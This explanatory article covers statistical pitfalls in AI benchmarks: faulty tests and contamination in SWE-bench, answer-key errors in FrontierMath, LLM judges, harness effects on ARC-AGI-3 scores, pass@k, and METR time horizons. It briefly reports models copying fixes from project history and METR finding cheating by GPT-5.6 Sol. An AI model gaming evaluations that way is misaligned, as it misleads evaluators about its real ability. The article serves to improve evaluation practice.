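Model A scores 7.5 points lower than the other model, although it is actually 5 points better. On 500 items, a 7.5-point gap would be statistically significant (p = 0.01, without pairing the items), so a careful significance test would support the wrong conclusion that Model A is worse.

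### Answers that models already knew

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's items or their solutions. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the code of its projects is public and developers train models on public code.

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1.

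OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item. GPT-5 was given the solutions and had 15 turns to get each model to reproduce them. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some items from memory. Given only an item's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers.

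Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed, along with the comment above them. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so the model could have known them without seeing the solution. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the 500 items each model could recite, or how many points this added to its score.

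If a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and passes all of those, and it solves the others at its true rate *p*, its expected score is

$$q=(1-c)\,p+c$$

A model with a true rate of 60% that has memorised a fifth of the items will score 68%. The gain is smaller for stronger models, because they would have solved most of the memorised items anyway. But even a very strong model gains a lot on items with faulty tests if it has memorised the names those tests require.

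Later models passed most of the items that OpenAI had found faulty. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.0%, or 485 of 500 items. Only 418 items were not among the 82 faulty ones, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty items. The score alone doesn't show why. The model may have learned the expected details in training or guessed them from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have been too quick to call items impossible. Models can also look up the original fix in a project's stored history, which is why Epoch AI deletes the later history before its tests.

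OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Testing for contamination with private and new problems

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, designed the benchmark to resist contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from projects under licences that make companies wary of training on the code. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale AI is holding back the remaining 858.

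If memorised items raise a model's public score, the model should do worse on the private tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the private one, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. By the simple formula, GPT-5's drop is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but Claude Opus 4.1's is not (p = 0.08).

Even a significant drop doesn't prove contamination, because the startups' tasks may be harder. Comparing the drops of several models helps distinguish the two explanations, since harder tasks should affect all the models similarly. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists the scores from Scale AI's leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 4.8 points and GPT-5.4 by 15.7, but each drop has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this is only weak evidence that the drops differ.

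The two scores also need to come from the same setup. Morph's table shows GPT-5 falling 27 points, from 41.8% to 14.9%. But Scale AI reported the 14.9% alongside a public score of 23.1%, and GPT-5 reached 41.8% on the same public tasks in a later run. Most of the 27 points therefore probably reflect a change of settings.

Models are less likely to have memorised solutions to new problems. Epoch AI gives models unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. According to the developers' published dates, the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested ended before the first of these solutions appeared, so no model could have memorised one.

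Evaluators can still miss some contamination when they use private or new problems. A model may have trained on tasks very similar to a private one, and evaluators who test a model on a developer's servers have to send the private tasks there. Once someone publishes solutions to new problems, later models may train on them. If a model does worse on new problems than on old ones, evaluators can't tell how much contamination raised its old scores unless the two sets are equally difficult.

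### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's design protected it from contamination better than from bad tests. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, so their judgments weren't fully independent of it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the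 30% estimate could be too low.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides a partial outside check on OpenAI's estimate. It describes one person's audit of the entire set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks whose tests are too lenient. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two reviews give about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the LessWrong range.

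The data company Datacurve measured the marking errors directly. Morph reports its finding that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24% of the time, though Scale AI has not confirmed this. If these are the rates *b* and *a* in the formula above, evaluators can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% ± 3.1 on the public set, which the correction raises to 78.5% ± 4.6. The real margin would be wider because Datacurve's rates are also estimates.

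However, the correction turns the score of 80.3% into an impossible 106%, so at least one of Datacurve's error rates must be wrong for that model. The model may have known or guessed what the narrow tests expected, in which case fewer of its correct solutions would have failed. Evaluators therefore need to measure the error rates separately for each model whose score they want to correct.

Scale AI released a second version of the public set, with 642 tasks, in September 2026. Morph says that the original developers' solutions pass on all of them. This shows that the tests run properly but not that they are fair, because a test that requires one particular function name will always pass the solution it was based on. The new version has 89 fewer tasks than the first, in which OpenAI had counted at least 200 broken ones, so Scale AI must have repaired the others, disagreed with OpenAI about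 them or left them in.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath also contained faulty questions, although its mathematics problems have single definite answers and so look easier to mark than software. Expert mathematicians had written and checked the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Reviewers then went through the problems by hand. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page describes the corrected version of 12 June, for which Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI reviewed its own benchmark, as OpenAI had with SWE-bench Verified.

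The corrections raised every model's score and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The formula predicts this result when error rates are about the same for every model.

The errors may also partly explain an earlier result. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined all the model runs it had and found that the models had together solved 57% of the problems. It estimated that this total would level off below 70% however often the models tried. Some of the unsolved problems probably had wrong answers in the key. More runs couldn't have revealed this, because a correct solution to such a problem is marked wrong every time.

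FrontierMath is also not equally private for every developer. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

### When a language model does the marking

Essays, medical advice and mathematical proofs have no simple answer key, so evaluators often use a language model to mark them. Like hidden tests, the model makes mistakes by passing some bad answers and failing some good ones.

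OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro gives a recent measure of how often AI reviewers miss problems. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the agents' review, which flagged 200, missed at least 49 of them, or 20%. It missed more if the engineers had cleared any of those 200. The agents were looking for faulty tasks and a researcher made the final decision, so this isn't the error rate of an AI judge that marks answers. That rate varies with the judge and the subject, so evaluators have to measure it on their own test.

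They can do this by having experts mark a random sample of answers that the judge has also marked. Suppose a judge marks 2,000 answers and accepts 70%. The judge and a panel of experts also mark another 200 answers from the same model, drawn in the same way. The judge accepts 142 of them (71%) and the experts accept 126 (63%). The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high, so subtracting 8 points from the original 70% gives a corrected score of 62%.

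This method is a simple form of what statisticians call prediction-powered inference. If $J$ is the judge's mark and $E$ the experts' mark, the corrected score is

$$\hat{p}=\bar{J}_{2000}+\left(\bar{E}_{200}-\bar{J}_{200}\right)$$

and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(J)}{2000}+\frac{\text{Var}(E-J)}{200}}$$

Suppose the judge was too generous on 20 of the 200 answers the experts marked and too harsh on 4. The corrected score is then 62%, with a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval of ± 5 points. The judge's marks alone would give 70% ± 2, an interval that excludes the corrected score. The experts' 200 marks alone would give 63% ± 7, so adding the judge's marks makes the estimate somewhat more precise.

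The more often the judge agrees with the experts, the smaller Var(*E*−*J*) becomes and the more useful the judge's marks are. The correction removes the judge's errors but not the experts'. To compare two models, evaluators need expert marks for both, because the judge's marks may favor one of them.

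## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A model's score depends on the software around it, called a harness, even when every item is fair and the marking is correct. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with a harness that treats every developer's models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations.

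### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it must work them out by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 25 public games and two private sets of 55. Astra's scores come from one of the private sets, called semi-private because the games pass through developers' servers during testing.

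The score depends on how many actions the model needs to complete each level. If a typical human player needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, its score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that plays the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores 40%. Good play on one level can make up for slow play on another, but a model can't score more than 100% on any game.

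ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing that slowly would earn at most 4% for the level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The human action count for a level is that of the middle-ranked player among those who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

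### What the model could remember

A game can last hundreds of turns, so a player needs to remember what it has learned. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

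The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. When OpenAI switched on both features for Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

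| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

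The two headline scores come from different rows of the table. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low effort. With 55 games and an average of 62.7%, the standard error is at most about 6.5 points however the scores are spread, so the choice of games can't explain the gap.

The smaller differences are harder to interpret, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each evaluation once and not to average. Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness, and the data can't show whether a repeat would give the same result. The 99.9% is only 1.3 points above the max-effort score, which is less than the value of a single game. (The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve runs cost more.)

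It is also unclear how much each feature contributed, since ARC Prize published results only for the two together. If Astra did no private reasoning at the setting in the bottom row, the adapter had none to preserve, and the 61-point gain there must have come from compaction or some other difference.

### Which score should count?

When it released the benchmark in March, ARC Prize refused to use any harness designed for these games. It had found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without such a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke, but scored 0% on another game with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with these harnesses mostly reflected the skill of the people who built them. It also predicted in its paper that the most general ideas from harness research would end up in the developers' own APIs, the interfaces through which programmers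 use the models.

OpenAI argues that retained reasoning and compaction are general-purpose features. It trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general API settings fair if they were not developed for the benchmark and are available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

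Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't access the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call. Both are partly right, because OpenAI's customers can switch the features on, but a rival company would need equivalents in its own API.

The Standard harness isn't perfectly neutral either. It gives every model the same interface, but it discards private reasoning, which hurts models that have learned to rely on it more than models that write their plans in their replies. ARC Prize now publishes both results and says they measure different things. The 62.7% score estimates how Astra compares with other models under the same minimal conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to handle. The 99.9% score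 estimates how well Astra plays with the features its developer built for it, so it is more relevant to people who will use those features.

When two models are tested in different harnesses, the gap between their scores combines the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, with a footnote that Astra had used a different harness. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, but later reported that Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra's lead over Sol in that harness is therefore 55 points, compared with 92 points in OpenAI's table.

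Other critics object to how OpenAI selects and revises its scores. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the max-effort run. The published post gives the higher score from the high-effort run. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort. According to TNW, Fortune found that the company had changed five other figures after publication. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when developers rerun evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was more forgiving because harnesses and grading often change in the last hours before a launch, but he wants companies to say what changed.

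The two scores don't settle whether Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is one, because the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### How much setups matter on other benchmarks

Epoch AI studied how results depend on the setup, starting with GPQA Diamond. Four widely used programs for running the test had different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. With different prompts and temperatures, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80%. Epoch AI did not consider these differences statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single configuration varied about as much. With one run per question, the difference between two configurations' scores has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if their results are independent. Comparing the configurations question by question could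 detect smaller differences.

Harnesses made a bigger difference on SWE-bench Verified, which requires the model to work through many steps with tools. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, by which Epoch AI apparently means percentage points. Epoch AI also cites a case similar to Astra's, in which the Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard format that most providers support.

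Scores for an open model can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosts, running GPQA Diamond four times each and keeping everything else the same. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Amazon's service didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. These faults affected newer models more than established ones.

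Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This is a sensible way to compare hosts, but it exaggerates the effect on published scores, because evaluators can often fix such errors before they publish. Epoch AI normally does this for its own leaderboard.

### When a specialised harness made no difference

METR usually tests models in two general-purpose harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate those actions. Critics suspected that models would do better in their developers' own programming products, so METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

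METR compared time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It resampled the data with the bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's harness was probably a little better for GPT-5, but this difference wasn't significant either.

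METR looked for technical faults in the runs where the specialised harnesses had done much worse, and corrected some answers that its scoring code had wrongly rejected. If anything, these checks favoured Claude Code and Codex. METR also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

The result doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good, because the comparison may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. METR also used GPT-5 rather than the version made for Codex. Both products are designed for a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user.

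The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 likely arises because METR's harnesses already gave the models what they needed for the tasks. ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, however, removed the model's earlier reasoning in games that require remembering it.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. If $\mu_h$ is a model's expected score in setup *h*, the best it could do is

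$$\mu^*=\max_h\,\mu_h$$

The expected score in any one setup is at most $\mu^*$, so an evaluation gives a lower bound on ability, apart from sampling error and provided that cheating or prior exposure to the answers didn't inflate the score. Showing that a model can't do something dangerous takes much more work than showing that it can, because a failure may result from the setup rather than a lack of ability.

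Reading a model's transcripts doesn't always reveal whether a low score comes from the model or the harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined replays of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and found that the model often understood what an action had done but failed to turn this into a general rule. OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of it to the harness. Evaluators have to change the setup and rerun the test to tell the two causes apart.

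More tokens, better tools and extra tries can all raise a score. In an additional test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers didn't have this help.

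An outside evaluator may not know which settings suit a model best. METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Because ability depends on the budget, evaluators should report a curve instead of a single score. Suppose two models, in an invented example, take the same test at four token limits:

| Token limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
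| 1 million | 40% | 40% |
| 2 million | 52% | 60% |
| 4 million | 61% | 67% |
| 8 million | 68% | 68% |

Models A and B both score 68% at the highest limit, but model A is still gaining 7 points each time the limit doubles, while model B has nearly stopped improving. That score is probably close to the best model B can do in this setup, but model A would probably score higher with a higher limit.

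METR draws such curves from a single set of runs by counting every run that hadn't finished by a given number of tokens as a failure. This takes fewer runs than repeating the test at each limit, but it can give different results, because METR tells the model how many tokens it has left, and a model with a smaller budget might work differently.

A higher effort setting doesn't always use a bigger budget. In the Standard harness, Astra's max-effort run scored highest of the six and cost the least, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns to finish it. A curve should therefore plot scores against the actual cost or number of tokens, as ARC Prize's leaderboard does with cost.

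### One success in *k* tries, or *k* successes

The number of tries affects the result even when the setup stays the same. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{success on all }k=p^k$$

At a success rate of 70%, the two measures soon diverge:

| Tries | At least one success | Success on every try |
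|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 2.8% |

Pass@k suits tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a system. Success on every try matters more when nobody supervises the agent.

To estimate either quantity from *n* runs with *c* successes on a task, evaluators can count the possible groups of *k* runs:

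$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{success on all }k\approx\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to pick three of those runs. One of these groups contains only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three tries is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five contain only successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding in all three tries is 35/120, or 29.2%.

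Evaluators should do this for each task and then average the results. Applying the simple formulas to a benchmark's average success rate would assume that all tasks are equally hard. For example, a model that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 70% for any number of tries.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, show how wrong the assumption can be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had a success rate of 55.9%, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it rarely or never solves. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it could solve nearly all the tasks, but not always on the first attempt.

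Researchers at Princeton make the same distinction in a study of agent reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the study, which covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that has the same average score but fails different tasks each time, because its users can avoid giving it the tasks it fails.

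The researchers used twelve metrics in four groups:

| Property | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, sequences of actions and use of resources stay the same over repeated runs |
| Robustness | How performance changes with reworded prompts, altered data formats and technical faults |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
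| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the harm is |

The researchers ran each task five times to measure consistency. Agents often coped well with technical faults but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

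Faulty marking can distort reliability results too. An agent appears overconfident if it is confident in a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong. When the researchers limited a customer-service benchmark to tasks with verified marking, predictability improved for almost all the agents.

### Measuring robustness by design

To measure robustness, evaluators should choose a set of reasonable setups before they see any results, and run them all on the same items. For example, three prompts, two harnesses and two effort settings make twelve setups.

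Testing combinations of settings is better than changing one setting at a time, because the effect of one can depend on another. Raising Astra's effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who varied effort only in the adapter would have concluded that it hardly matters.

Some of the spread between setups is just luck, and repeated runs show how much. If setups vary independently of luck, the variances add up, so

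$$\text{SD}_{\text{setup}}=\sqrt{\text{SD}_{\text{observed}}^2-\text{SD}_{\text{luck}}^2}$$

For example, suppose a model averages 80% on 200 items across twelve setups. Its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across setups and 2 points across repeats of the same setup. The standard deviation due to the setups is then √(4² − 2²), or about 3.5 points. If the scores ranged from 73% to 87%, the evaluators could report "80%, with a 95% sampling interval of about ±5.5 points; scores in twelve setups ranged from 73% to 87%".

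Evaluators should keep the sampling interval separate from the spread across setups, because testing more items shrinks only the interval. The spread depends on which setups they considered reasonable, so they should list those setups. Averaging a broken harness's score with the others makes little sense.

### When rankings survive

Scores that depend on the setup can still be useful for ranking models. Quanta Magazine reports that Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks, has studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their flaws. Part of his answer is that rankings are often more stable than scores. In the classic example, Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure in 2019 to build a new test set. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 points, but their order changed very little.

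A ranking stays the same if the change affects all the models in roughly the same way. Hardt and his colleagues have pointed out that this condition isn't met for language models when some have been trained more than others on a type of task. They suggest giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them, though outside evaluators can rarely do this with commercial models.

Some models may have scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 because they had more practice with similar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official harness, compared with roughly 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. But on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, it was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The creator of Witness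 thinks the pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

The choice of harness can also change which model scores higher. In the official harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, but this isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's score because it comes from the public games and Opus 5's comes from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its later testing policy. Evaluators would have to run both models on the same games to find out which is better with its developer's features.

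The same applies to Astra's lead over Opus 5, which is 32.5 points in the Standard harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia, so the benchmark may no longer separate the two models when the harness gives them enough help.

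## METR's estimates of time horizons

METR's time horizons measure the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. This makes time horizons easier to interpret than a score such as GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which an employer couldn't use to judge how big a job the model could take on. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence about the speed of AI progress.

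In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon on METR's chart, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally.

### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's suite at the time, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. One of the longest requires the programmer to match payments that arrive in different currencies and from different time zones. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* gives its recorded human time as 23 hours and 37 minutes.

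METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals to attempt it and timing them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement.

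The AI model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and software marks each run as a success or a failure. METR then checks suspicious runs for cheating, which became a serious problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that a model's probability of success on a task of length *t* is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

This logistic curve falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It has two unknowns for each AI model, the task length *h* at which the curve crosses 50% and the slope $\beta$, which determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

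To estimate them, METR's software looks for the values that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\left[S_i\ln p_i+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the share of runs in which the model solved task *i*, and $p_i$ is the share the curve predicts. The weight $w_i$ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of ¼, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

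Solving the first equation for *t* gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability *p*:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 50% horizon, the bracket equals 1 and $t_{50}=h$. For the 80% horizon, the bracket equals ¼ and

$$t_{80}=h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

### What the curve predicts for Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Its slope was therefore ln 4 / ln(719/70), or about 0.6. With this slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third.

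| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| About 120 hours | 20% |

These percentages are averages over tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success on an individual task can differ greatly from the average. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs by one model on one task and found that in 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The logistic model would predict about 60% if runs were independent.

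A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 works for 12 hours, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Within each family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws runs. It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

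The interval therefore includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from random variation between runs, but not from errors in the human completion times or from the logistic curve being the wrong model.

### Why the upper limit is 66 hours

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model nearly always solves and tasks that it nearly always fails. A model with a horizon of 1 hour and the slope of Opus 4.6 would fall to 20% success on tasks of about 10 hours, and the suite has such tasks. Opus 4.6 would fall to 20% only on tasks of about 120 hours, four times as long as the longest task in the suite.

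The few long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed are therefore the main evidence against a much longer horizon. If a bootstrap sample leaves out several of them, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until task lengths reach days. Leaving out some of the long tasks it solved shifts the estimate less, because its many successes on shorter tasks keep the horizon from falling far. This is why the interval's upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower bound.

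Larger task suites make estimates of time horizons more precise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's first suite, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to a comment on *how to game the metr plot*. METR considered the upper limit likely to be noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, and the intervals for recent models became significantly narrower.

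The improvement didn't last long, because Opus 4.6 came out a week later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models but that nobody could say by how much. In May, with the suite by then close to saturation, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

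### How failing an easy task can lengthen the horizon

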